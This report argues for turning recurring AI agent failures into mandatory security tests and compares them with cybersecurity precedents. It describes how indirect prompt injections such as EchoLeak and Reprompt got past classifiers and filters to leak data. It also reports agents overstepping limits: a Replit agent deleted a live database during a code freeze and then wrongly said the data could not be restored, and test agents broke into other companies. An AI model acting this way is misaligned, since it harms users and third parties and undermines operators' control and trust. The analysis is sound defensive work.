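# Standards-Based Security Requirements for AI Agents: From Repeated Incidents to Mandatory Tests

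## What would it mean to turn repeated incidents into a required test?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses tools such as a browser, a code runner or an email account to pursue a goal over many steps. Agents keep failing in a few recognisable ways, such as obeying an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page or doing more than their operators authorised. Standards-based security requirements, which are still mostly a proposal for agents, would work roughly like fire codes and crash tests. Someone would collect reports of these failures, find the weakness they share and write a rule that makes every company check for it.

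### Why an agent's failures are a security matter

Builders connect an AI agent's model to outside systems, so an agent that goes wrong can send an email or delete a database, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong produces a bad answer. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in 2026), part of the US government's standards institute, NIST, works on agent security. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked for evidence and imposed no duties, describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools and lets it choose among actions. People can run such systems with little or no oversight.

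Besides its tools, an agent that works in someone's mailbox or payment system has credentials, such as passwords or access tokens, so it acts with that person's authority even when it makes a mistake. To do useful work, it also reads web pages, emails and documents that strangers wrote. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, attributes the attack known as prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. In a direct prompt injection the user types the malicious text, while in an indirect one the attacker hides it in material the agent reads. CAISI also calls the indirect form agent hijacking, and gives data theft and the running of malicious code as examples of the harm.

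The Forum's example is an email from an unknown sender whose hidden text directs the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if the agent reads text from strangers, can reach private data, and can communicate with the outside, a combination some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of these, for instance by letting the agent write only to approved recipients, makes the theft much harder but also makes the agent less useful. The same injected text may do little harm in a tightly sealed environment and a great deal where the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords.

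A rule aimed only at hackers would miss out-of-scope actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the agent's operator authorised and that no attacker told it to take. CAISI lists this kind of risk alongside attacks and planted backdoors. It says that a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten a system's confidentiality or integrity, for example by meeting the literal terms of its goal in a way nobody wanted.

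### Standards, requirements and tests

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standards body adopts for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". It can set out test methods as well as the qualities a product must have. In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and the provisions can be very specific. Coglianese's guide for law teachers, *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards* (2022), quotes a fire code that forbids open-flame devices inside a crop maze.

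Voluntary standards gain force when laws, contracts, courts or large buyers rely on them. A legislature or agency can incorporate a standard by reference, which makes it binding by citing it in law without copying it out. NIST's *Use of Standards by U.S. Federal Agencies* describes a database of the standards that federal regulations cite in this way. Two companies can write a standard into a contract, and courts can look to one when they decide how much care a business owed its customers. A large buyer can refuse to deal with uncertified suppliers even if no statute requires certification. Coglianese notes that private standards may in practice shape behaviour as much as any public law.

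A requirement, a safeguard and a test are different things, though people often confuse them. The NIST manual *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) distinguishes them. It explains how to check organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive government data. One requirement in the manual is that only designated people may hold privileged accounts, which have power over the system itself. The safeguard is whatever enforces that limit, such as access-control software. More generally, a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a failure, and for an agent it may sit inside the model or around it. An assessor can then examine the documents and settings, interview the administrators, or test the safeguard by operating it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

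A company can therefore have the safeguard and still fail the test. The assessor records either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". The second finding also applies when the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so missing evidence does not count in the company's favour.

### The proposal

In September 2026, the trade publication SC Media ran a commentary by Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, co-founders of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). They cite two recent incidents in which agents broke out of test settings and into real companies' systems, and they argue that no company can learn about every possible failure from its own agents alone. Many firms build agents on similar models and connect them to similar systems, so a weakness at one firm probably exists at others. They propose that when the same weakness keeps appearing at different companies, standards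 can require the rest to check their own agents for it. They add that standards should require safeguards designed to prevent any type of attack that keeps succeeding.

Kvist and Dattani don't say how many repeated incidents would trigger a rule or which body would decide. They also don't say what would make the resulting standard compulsory, though they note that insurers can push companies to fix a weakness that keeps leading to claims.

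AIUC has a financial interest in the idea. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company launched with $15 million from investors and planned to offer three products together: a standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits against it, and liability insurance priced according to how safe the audited system is. Kvist told her that he expected insurance for agents to be a $500 billion market by 2030. AIUC gains when buyers treat standards and audits as necessary, but it also has a reason to want the tests to find real faults, because an insurer that covers a badly tested agent pays for the damage. Both interests are relevant to who should write and mark the tests, though neither settles whether the proposal is sound.

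The commentary contains two different demands. A test obligation requires a company to run a stated kind of test for a weakness in its agent, before or during use, and to act on the result by whatever means it chooses. A duty to have a protection requires the company to install a particular measure, such as human approval before any payment, even if its agent has never shown the weakness.

A duty to test suits a problem that people can reproduce but do not yet know how to fix. Prompt injection comes close to this, since the Frontier Model Forum describes research on defences as still maturing and advises against relying on detection alone. The duty is weak unless it also requires companies to act on the result, because a company could otherwise run the test, file a bad score and carry on. A duty to have a protection is easier to inspect, but an inspector who sees an approval button learns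 little about whether it works. The Forum warns that users may click through such prompts without reading them, leaving only the illusion of oversight. The choice between these duties is related to a wider one among prescriptive requirements, which specify the safeguard, outcome-based requirements, which specify the result, and management-based requirements, which oblige an organisation to assess its own risks and follow its own plan.

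A rule can also combine the two duties. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a hypothetical agent that tries to pay an unauthorised refund. The objective is for the agent to use only approved tools and stay within its set limits. The tool settings, transaction caps and records of tool calls provide evidence of protection. An assessor provides separate evidence by trying to make the agent exceed its authority. Settings that appear correct can still fail this test, which gives the company a specific problem to fix.

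### From one incident to a binding test

Turning an incident at one company into a test at another takes several steps, and an invented example shows where each could go wrong. Suppose a purchasing department gives an agent a browser and a mailbox and asks it to compare suppliers' prices. One supplier's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reader to email the department's latest contract to an outside address. The agent reads the instruction and sends the contract.

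In their SC Media commentary, Kvist and Dattani want the incident record to show what the agent saw and did and how people and security systems responded. The record should include a saved copy of the page, because the owner can remove the white text the next day, before investigators see it. AIUC advises against treating the model's written reasoning as the record, since it may not match the steps the model took. A log of retrieved content, tool calls, permissions and approvals is easier to verify. If a mail filter had blocked the message, the event would have been a near miss, meaning it could have caused harm but did not. A record of that would also be valuable because it would identify a safeguard that worked.

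Companies then have to share their incident records, which they hesitate to do because the records could expose them to lawsuits or reveal sensitive information. Kvist and Dattani point to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports of incidents and near misses, and to CyberAcuView, through which insurers pool data on cyber risk. They also suggest anonymous reports, but they do not discuss how anonymity makes it harder to tell two incidents from one incident that two parties reported. That distinction matters if repeated incidents trigger a new rule.

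The next step is to sort incidents into classes. An incident class is a group of incidents that share an attack path or a failed safeguard, so that one test could detect the weakness behind them all. Sorting by consequence would put the contract leak in the same class as thefts that began with a stolen password, which no single test would catch. The contract leak would be in a class of its own if incidents were sorted by the exact wording of the white text, even though the same trick works in an email. AIUC proposes a minimum vocabulary that would make different companies' reports comparable: the source of the failure, the way the system failed, the consequence, how and when someone noticed, the configuration affected, the control that limited the loss, and the correction.

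Finding the failed safeguard takes judgement, because in the purchasing case several failed together. The model followed a hidden line in the page it was reading, no filter caught that line, the mailbox could send to anyone, and nobody had to approve the message. An investigator who blames the model will propose a test of the model, while one who blames the open mailbox will propose a limit on recipients, which might have stopped the leak even if the model had still followed the hidden line. AIUC similarly says that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a company has adequate control over the whole system it has deployed.

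A committee can now draft a requirement, which might be that an agent that reads outside pages must not send its user's data to an unapproved recipient because of text in those pages. To test this, an assessor hides instructions in many pages, gives the agent ordinary purchasing tasks and measures the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wants. The original white-text page can serve as a regression test, which checks whether a known failure has come back. Companies can easily prepare for a fixed page, so the assessor would also need adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or adjusts against the particular defence in place. The committee must then specify what attack success rate is too high and what the company must do about it.

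For this class, the committee could build on CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which covers how to test for this attack. It would have less to draw on for other classes, since the Frontier Model Forum reports that many agent security issues lack standardised benchmarks or adversarial testing methods.

At this point the standard is still voluntary. A bank might write it into its contract with the agent's vendor, an insurer might require the agent to pass the test before offering coverage, or a regulator might cite the standard in a binding rule. Each route reaches different companies, and a vendor with less demanding customers could avoid both the contract and insurance requirements.

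Enforcement requires someone to verify that the vendor ran the test and met the threshold. Standards professionals call this conformity assessment, which Coglianese says includes testing products and accrediting both test methods and testers. Enforcement also requires a consequence for failure, such as a lost certificate, a cancelled contract or a fine.

The vendor's passing result starts to go out of date immediately. AIUC lists changes that should prompt a targeted reassessment, including a new model version, a new tool, wider permissions and a newly identified capability. Any of these could reopen the weakness in the purchasing agent even if the standard stays the same. The standard also becomes outdated as attackers switch from white text to other methods or designers find a structure that blocks the attack entirely, so somebody must have the power to amend or retire it. For standards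 that the European Commission requests, the European Union allows only representatives of the national standards bodies to decide on adoption, revision and withdrawal. If a committee only added tests, companies would keep paying to check for failures that no longer occur and have less money and attention for current ones.

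## Which failures of AI agents keep recurring?

The purchasing agent and its white text are invented, but security researchers have more than once made real products leak data in much the same way. Leaks through indirect prompt injection are therefore an obvious candidate for an incident class. The other three candidates are attacks through compromised tools and software packages, destructive actions by agents with more permissions than they needed, and out-of-scope actions during training or testing. The published cases differ considerably in how much harm they did and how much people outside the company concerned know about the cause.

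### Hidden instructions that leak data

EchoLeak, the best documented case, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. The security firm Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details were published in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how a single email got past three safeguards.

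Microsoft used a classifier, a program that sorts incoming text into suspicious and harmless, to catch injected instructions. The attacker's email passed because it read like an ordinary request to a human colleague. It stayed in the mailbox until the user asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email along with internal files. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so the email's hidden instructions told it to put the most sensitive details it found into a web address in its answer. An output filter should have stripped out that address, but it recognised only the usual link notation and missed an alternative one.

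The researchers used an image instead of a link because the user's browser loads images automatically, whereas the user has to click a link. Microsoft's last safeguard limited the browser to approved domains, but one of these belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a preview service that fetches any address it receives. The service then sent the request, including the stolen data, to the attacker's server. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email, so the user would have seen a broken image at most.

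ShareLeak affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom agents. Capsule Security, another security firm, found that a stranger could use a public form to make such an agent reveal company data. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in an international incident monitor, also covers a similar flaw that Capsule found in Salesforce's Agentforce. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21520*, the public vulnerability record, classes ShareLeak as command injection, a weakness much older than language models. It occurs when a program fails to neutralise text that another component will treat as a command.

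Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, that starts when the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link. The link contains a prompt, which Copilot runs as though the user had typed it. Copilot had a safeguard against sending personal data to outside addresses, but it covered only the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice. In their test, the safeguard removed a secret phrase from the first request but not the second. Their server then sent further instructions, each based on what Copilot had just revealed, and the exchange continued even if the user closed the chat. Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, according to Harper's *This Copilot Exploit Bypasses Safeguards, Steals Data, Even After Chat Is Closed*.

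Reprompt only partly fits the class. Its opening instruction arrives in the user's own prompt box, so it is closer to a direct injection written by a stranger. Only the server's follow-up messages are indirect. A test that planted text only in emails and web pages would miss the opening instruction.

Attackers repeat their methods for getting data out more closely than their methods for getting instructions in. EchoLeak sent data out through Teams. In June 2026 Varonis disclosed another one-click attack on Copilot, and SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* explains that part of it relied on getting Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to make a request for the attacker. Three more flaws, which Cato AI Labs named ReLeak, followed later that year. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot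 rejected a blunt instruction but followed the same instruction when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. One of the three attacks again sent the data out through a trusted Microsoft service. In another, Copilot saved a document containing the attacker's link, and a background service that inspects new files visited the link. Microsoft's fixes seem to have closed particular routes without solving the general problem that trusted services will visit an address an attacker supplies.

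This kind of leak also affects companies other than Microsoft. When EchoLeak became public, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he had already seen it in a dozen products. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'* (2025), he attributes such leaks to the "lethal trifecta" described earlier.

There is no public evidence that criminals used EchoLeak, Reprompt or ReLeak, and STAR Labs' *Copilot Studio* (2026) lists ShareLeak as not exploited. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, meaning that it worked against a product in use, and write that private disclosure and a timely patch prevented harm. The absence of known victims is only weak reassurance, because a victim who sees nothing worse than a broken image is unlikely to report a theft.

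### Compromised tools and packages

Agents depend on plug-ins, packages and tool servers that other people write. An attacker who controls one of these can attack the agent without hiding text in an email.

In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an unofficial package that let agents send email through the Postmark service, was copying every outgoing email to an outside address. The package's author had published fifteen harmless versions before adding the line of code that did this. No test of the model's behaviour would have found a fault, because the agents did exactly what their users asked. The missing safeguard was a check of the update's contents.

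Two months earlier, an attacker used an access token with too many permissions to insert a prompt into the code of Amazon Q Developer, a programming agent. The prompt instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version to users, but according to its security bulletin, a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running.

In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. The malware looked for AI agents the developer had already installed, ran them with their approval prompts switched off, and had them search the machine for passwords and keys. It then posted the stolen data to public code repositories.

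The agent played a different part in each of these attacks. With postmark-mcp, the tool itself stole data. With Amazon Q, the attacker aimed a prompt at the agent, and with Nx, ordinary malware used the agent as a search tool. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which collected the views of 23 experts on how to report agent incidents, stresses that reports must let readers distinguish between two related cases: a tampered tool can steal credentials, and an untampered tool can do damage when an injected instruction makes the agent call it. In all three attacks, someone installed or shipped outside code without noticing that it had changed. Checking the origin and content of updates could catch all three, but this tests the software supply chain and only incidentally the agent.

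### Permissions that allow destruction

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his approval. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

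The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent's credentials still let it alter live data. Masad's remedy, separate databases, would have protected that data even if the agent had ignored the instruction.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that a similar event had occurred at Amazon two months earlier, when the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and rebuilt a computing environment and interrupted a service for 13 hours. Amazon disputed the cause, blaming misconfigured access controls that had given an engineer wider permissions than intended. It said the disruption was limited to a cost-reporting tool in one region. It also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

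If Amazon is right, this class of failure may not need a new test, because ordinary security standards already tell companies to limit access to what a job requires. The Replit case counts somewhat against that view. A human programmer with the same access, whose client had just declared a freeze, would probably have left the database alone, and companies routinely rely on such restraint when they grant broad permissions. Excess access is therefore more likely to cause damage when an agent has it, though the remedy is still to limit that access.

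### Out-of-scope actions in training and testing

The largest case began in July 2026, when agents whose cybersecurity skills OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

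Other developers then disclosed cases of their own, which Boston 25 News lists in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package from one of those models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two.

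The start-up Irregular ran the tests in all three developers' cases, so these failures are less separate than they appear. Its spokesperson said that Meta's incident came from the same fault in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A standards body that waited for one weakness to appear at several companies could have treated these disclosures as enough evidence and written a rule about one contractor's network settings.

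The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to accidental internet access, because the institute had left access on deliberately. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in the real world across 10 of 122 runs, and that investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had also switched off some of the developers' safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do, so the figures don't give a failure rate for products on sale. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) identifies the model as Mythos 5. Anthropic's own review found that the model was very difficult to steer away from the attack once it had begun,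 even after it was told that it was dealing with real people.

Agents have also taken out-of-scope actions outside hacking exercises. Anthropic asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam. In September 2026 OpenAI published six incidents, the first under its new disclosure framework according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). In one, according to *A felhasználóval való kapcsolatod egyenrangú* (444.hu, 2026), a model answering a routine question found a programming key on the internet and used it without permission. In another, a model had solved a task correctly but needed an online source to cite, so it uploaded its own file to the web.

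Two safeguards failed in these cases. In the Anthropic and Meta tests, a misconfigured environment let the agents reach the internet, and checking the network before the test would have revealed the error. In the British tests and the Philadelphia case, the agents had internet access by design and only their instructions set the limits of the task, so a network check would have found nothing wrong.

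### Sorting the same incidents in different ways

The most useful way to classify incidents depends on who is using the classification. Someone designing a defence against attackers will sort incidents by how the attack got in. An engineer repairing a product needs to know which safeguard failed, and an insurer may care most about the loss. The table shows five of the cases classified in all three ways.

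| Case | How it began | Safeguard that failed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | A stranger's email | Input classifier, link filter, list of approved domains | None; researchers found it first |
| postmark-mcp | A malicious update | Review of outside code | Copies of users' emails sent to an outside address |
| Replit | An ordinary work session, no attacker | Limits on access to live data | Loss of a live database, later restored |
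| Meta's test | A security exercise, no attacker | Isolation from the internet | Break-in at another company |
| Mythos 5 in the British test | A security exercise, no attacker | Instructions about the limits of the task | None; the maintainer refused |

The failed safeguard is the most useful basis for writing a test because an assessor can try to break it. Grouping incidents by harm would put EchoLeak and postmark-mcp together, since both expose private messages, but the test that catches one would miss the other. The incidents in the last three rows began in the same way, but separating databases would not have helped Meta, and sealing the network would not have protected Replit's customer.

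Existing catalogues mix these approaches. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The ten categories are:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse and exploitation
- identity and privilege abuse
- supply chain vulnerabilities
- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
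- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents

Some of these categories, such as memory poisoning, describe a route of attack, while "cascading failures" describes how damage spreads. The data leaks fit under goal hijack and the poisoned packages under supply chain, but the Replit deletion could go under tool misuse, privilege abuse or rogue agents. The list works well as a reminder of what to consider, but two people who used it to count incidents could easily get different totals.

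MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, lists attackers' tactics, meaning their goals at each stage, and the techniques they use to achieve them. It can lay out an attack like EchoLeak as a sequence from indirect prompt injection to the removal of data, which helps testers reproduce it step by step. ATLAS has no obvious place for the Replit incident, which involved no attacker. The underlying difficulty, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe it, is that conventional security reporting assumes a malicious outsider and a victim who operates the system. That assumption fails when an agent breaks into another company during a test, because the operator runs the system that caused the harm and the other company is the victim.

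Even a single, thoroughly studied attack can fall under several categories of risk. Reddy and Gujral matched the steps of the EchoLeak attack to an older OWASP list for applications built on language models, and the steps fell under five of its ten categories, including prompt injection, excessive agency and insecure output handling. They also matched each step to security controls in a NIST catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on where information may flow. The mapping to controls is closer to what a standards committee needs, because a company can put each control in place and an assessor can examine it.

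Some academic papers have proposed sorting attacks by the part of the agent they reach. Pustozerova and colleagues place EchoLeak and ShareLeak under the agent's data and Reprompt under its context, which separates three leaks that sorting by attack path would group together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 publications, separates threats within the agent's perception, reasoning and actions from threats that come through its surroundings, its stored memory or other agents. Developers can use these categories to decide where to look, but a committee learns less from them about which failures have happened repeatedly.

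### What the counts measure

Pustozerova and colleagues chart incidents from the OECD's monitor, which gathers reports of AI incidents and hazards, and separately mark those that involve agents, those with a catalogued vulnerability and those with an AI security label. They report that incidents are increasing and that language models and agents account for a large fraction of them. They also say that there is extensive research on attacks but relatively few documented operational incidents, because attackers still find phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers cheaper and more reliable.

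The monitor can blur that difference, as its entry on ShareLeak shows. The AI-generated text classes ShareLeak as an incident with realised harm, on the ground that someone had exploited the flaw in practice. STAR Labs' listing gives Microsoft's assessment as "Not Exploited" and rates the available exploit code as unproven. The automatic labelling most likely misclassified the researchers' demonstration as an attack. A chart built on such labels may still correctly show that attention to agents is growing, but it can't show how often criminals succeed.

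Other tallies focus on agents that went beyond what their operators intended. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, counts roughly 30 disclosures by AI laboratories between July and October 2026. His wider tally lists more than 80 incidents, about half of which affected outsiders. The article is an opinion piece from a security vendor, which benefits from a high count, though the count could still be accurate. Another vendor, Manifold Security, had logged 59 publicly reported incidents by the end of October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*.

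Mills (2026) reported a much larger figure in *Scoop*, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* notes that the total comes from unnamed sources and includes both ordinary internal tests, in which staff attack their own systems, and cases where agents got past safety measures. Many of the events are not public. Dividing 30 or 59 by tens of thousands would not give an estimate of how much the laboratories conceal, because the figures measure different things.

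Companies disclose incidents selectively. Google confirmed its three break-ins after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. In September, Australia's prime minister made public that an OpenAI agent had got into a government statistics portal in June 2026, and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. In Manifold's ledger, the median delay between an agent's first action and disclosure is 70 days. A company that discloses incidents openly will also appear to have more of them than a competitor that keeps quiet. OpenAI's six new reports include models that hid errors or invented data, which other companies might not count as security incidents.

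Manifold found that companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of the incidents and the exact model and version in 12%. Outsiders can therefore sort most of the cases by what happened, but they lack a full account of why it happened in about three quarters of them. The best basis for a test is the safeguard that failed, so most of the public record is of limited use for writing tests.

Nobody has a reliable count of the agents in use. Companies have deployed many more of them since 2025, and researchers and journalists now look much harder for failures. Reported incidents could therefore rise even if each agent became safer.

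### Which classes are well enough evidenced

Data leaks through injected instructions are the best-supported example of a recurring weakness. Several research teams have reproduced them in products from more than one company and published enough detail for others to check the steps. The repeated use of trusted services to carry data out is a narrower pattern that a tester could look for directly. The record has no confirmed victims. This matters for estimating losses but much less for requiring tests, because once researchers have demonstrated a weakness, a company can test for it before a criminal has used it.

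Out-of-scope actions during training and testing are also a recurring failure, and they include more real intrusions than the data leaks do. The evidence comes from several developers and from outside investigators. However, a committee should count the Irregular cases carefully and separate failures to isolate test environments from cases where agents exceed the limits of their task. It should also be cautious about applying the results to agents on sale, since many of the known cases involved unreleased models, hacking exercises or missing safeguards.

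Attacks through compromised tools and packages undoubtedly recur in software generally, and the Nx and postmark-mcp cases did real damage. They are less established as a recurring failure of agents, because the agent plays a large part in some attacks and almost none in others. Pustozerova and colleagues list whether vulnerabilities and incidents generalise from one system to another as an open research problem, and the answer is especially uncertain for these attacks.

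Of the four failures, destructive actions through excessive permissions are the least documented. Replit's customer lost data and Amazon's customers lost a service for some hours, but two cases, one with a disputed cause, don't establish how common the failure is among agents. They do support a requirement to limit an agent's access to live systems, which would be sensible even if no similar incident happened again.

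## How did cybersecurity standards turn repeated attacks into requirements?

Long before anyone deployed AI agents, criminals and spies repeated the same attacks against many organisations, and standards bodies and governments wrote rules to stop them. Three of the four cases below each produced a rule against one kind of attack: card theft through scripts on payment pages, the hijacking of devices that share a factory password, and intrusions that go unnoticed inside power companies' networks. The fourth produced a government list of software flaws that attackers already use, with a deadline for fixing each one.

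### Card skimming on payment pages

In 2018 criminals stole card details as customers typed them into the Ticketmaster and British Airways websites. Ticketmaster had put an outside supplier's chatbot on its payment page, and the attackers altered the chatbot's code at the supplier. They broke into British Airways' own systems and altered a script, a small program that the customer's browser downloads and runs. Both altered scripts copied the card details and sent them to the attackers. The British Airways script ran from 21 August to 5 September.

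The payments still went through, so customers had no reason to complain. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Page Security and Preventing E-Skimming* (2025) calls this silent skimming and warns that it can continue for a long time. In the other common version, a fake form takes the card number and shows an error, and then the real form appears. Merchants usually discover this version sooner because customers report having to pay twice. Any script on the page, even one meant only to count visitors, may be able to read what the customer types. One supplier's script can also load others from companies the merchant has never dealt with.

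The Council publishes the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which covers companies that handle card data. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, added two requirements. Requirement 6.4.3 covers every script on a payment page. The company must have a way to confirm that each script is authorised and has not been tampered with, and must keep an inventory with a written reason for each one. Under Requirement 11.6.1, the company must also have a mechanism that alerts staff to unauthorised changes to the page as the customer's browser receives it. The mechanism must run at least weekly, unless the company's own risk analysis supports a different interval.

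The inventory would have required Ticketmaster to justify running a chatbot on its payment page. At British Airways, a weekly check could have found the altered script within a week, which would have shortened the theft but not prevented it. The Council acknowledges this gap and recommends more frequent or real-time monitoring where companies can manage it. Neither requirement specifies a product or technique, and PCI DSS also has a "customised approach" that lets companies meet a requirement's aim in their own way.

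Companies show that they comply through either an on-site audit or a self-assessment questionnaire each year (usd, *PCI Council Released Update of SAQ A*, 2025). Card brands and the banks that process merchants' payments, not the Council, enforce the standard, decide who complies, and set the terms on which a merchant may take cards. The two requirements were recommended practice until 31 March 2025, when they became mandatory, about six and a half years after the British Airways theft.

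Two months before that deadline, the Council removed both requirements from Self-Assessment Questionnaire A, a short form for merchants that leave all handling of card data to outside payment companies. Many small online shops use it. Merchants using the form must instead confirm that their site is "not susceptible to attacks from scripts" that could affect their payment system. *Important Updates Announced for Merchants Validating to Self-Assessment Questionnaire A* (Malone, 2025) attributes the change to feedback about how complex the requirements were to implement.

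Nobody could honestly make that promise if it were taken literally, and merchants asked what it meant. The PCI Security Standards Council's *FAQ Clarifies New SAQ A Eligibility Criteria for E-Commerce Merchants* offers two ways to meet the criterion. The merchant can use techniques such as those in the two requirements, or get its payment company to confirm that the payment form, when installed as instructed, protects the page against script attacks. Merchants that send customers to a separate payment site are exempt.

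As Malone says, the change leaves the underlying requirements in PCI DSS intact, but many merchants now have an easier way to comply. In May 2025 the PCI Security Standards Council's *Update to FAQ 1331* (2025) extended this option to some merchants that undergo a full assessment. If the merchant and its assessor agree that a questionnaire's requirements are enough to secure the merchant's site, they can use that questionnaire as a guide to which requirements apply. The Council narrowed the reach of its remedy just before it took effect, even though it had identified the attack, written specific requirements and allowed three years for preparation.

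The Council's guidance reports that skimming has increased significantly in recent years. The guidance came out in the same month that the requirements became mandatory, so it cannot show whether they reduced theft. Any later comparison would also have to account for merchants that moved to outside payment pages, because moving changes their exposure whether or not they check their scripts.

### Default passwords and the Mirai botnet

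Mirai was malware that spread in 2016 by taking over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers. It searched the internet for these devices and tried to log in with about sixty common factory username and password combinations. Manufacturers had shipped whole product lines with the same password, and many owners never changed it. The attackers used the hijacked devices as a botnet, a network that floods a target with traffic on command. In October 2016 they attacked Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites' addresses, and many people could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other large sites for hours.

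The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for connected consumer devices in October 2018, and its first guideline was to have no default passwords. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The standard requires any password on a device that has left its factory-default state to be unique to that device or chosen by the user. A second provision covers how manufacturers generate unique passwords, because passwords numbered in sequence would satisfy the first provision but still be easy to guess.

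In August 2021 ETSI published a companion test specification, TS 103 701, with instructions for checking each provision. The assessor first reads the manufacturer's description of how the device handles passwords and judges whether that design would meet the provision. The assessor then examines the device to see whether it behaves as described, so a product can fail even if its documented design is good. Of the four cases, this is the closest to what Kvist and Dattani want for agents, because the requirement comes with a published test that any competent laboratory can run.

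EN 303 645 is voluntary, but the UK made the password rule binding through the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act. The Act became law in December 2022, and its security requirements took effect on 29 April 2024, about seven and a half years after the attack on Dyn. Regulations under the Act ban universal default passwords and unique passwords that follow a simple sequence. A manufacturer that meets the matching provisions of EN 303 645 counts as complying with the password rule. Manufacturers must supply a statement of compliance with the product but do not need an independent test. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the law, and the maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

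California moved much faster. In 2018 it passed a law requiring connected devices to have either a unique password or a step that makes users set new login details before first use. The law took effect in January 2020. Britain adopted much the same technical remedy, so its extra four years came more from starting with a voluntary code and an international standard than from difficulty finding a fix.

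The rule is unusually clear, but its effect on botnets is hard to measure. It doesn't cover devices people already own, and botnets can still infect cameras in countries without such a law. Mirai's creator also published its source code in 2016, and others adapted it to exploit software flaws, which attackers can do even when a device has a strong password. Inspectors can check that new cameras no longer share a password, but this doesn't show whether attacks have decreased.

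### Monitoring inside the power grid's networks

In December 2020, investigators revealed that spies had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management product made by SolarWinds. Thousands of organisations installed the update because it came from a supplier they trusted. Defences at the edge of a network did little to stop the intruders, who arrived inside approved software and could then move between machines.

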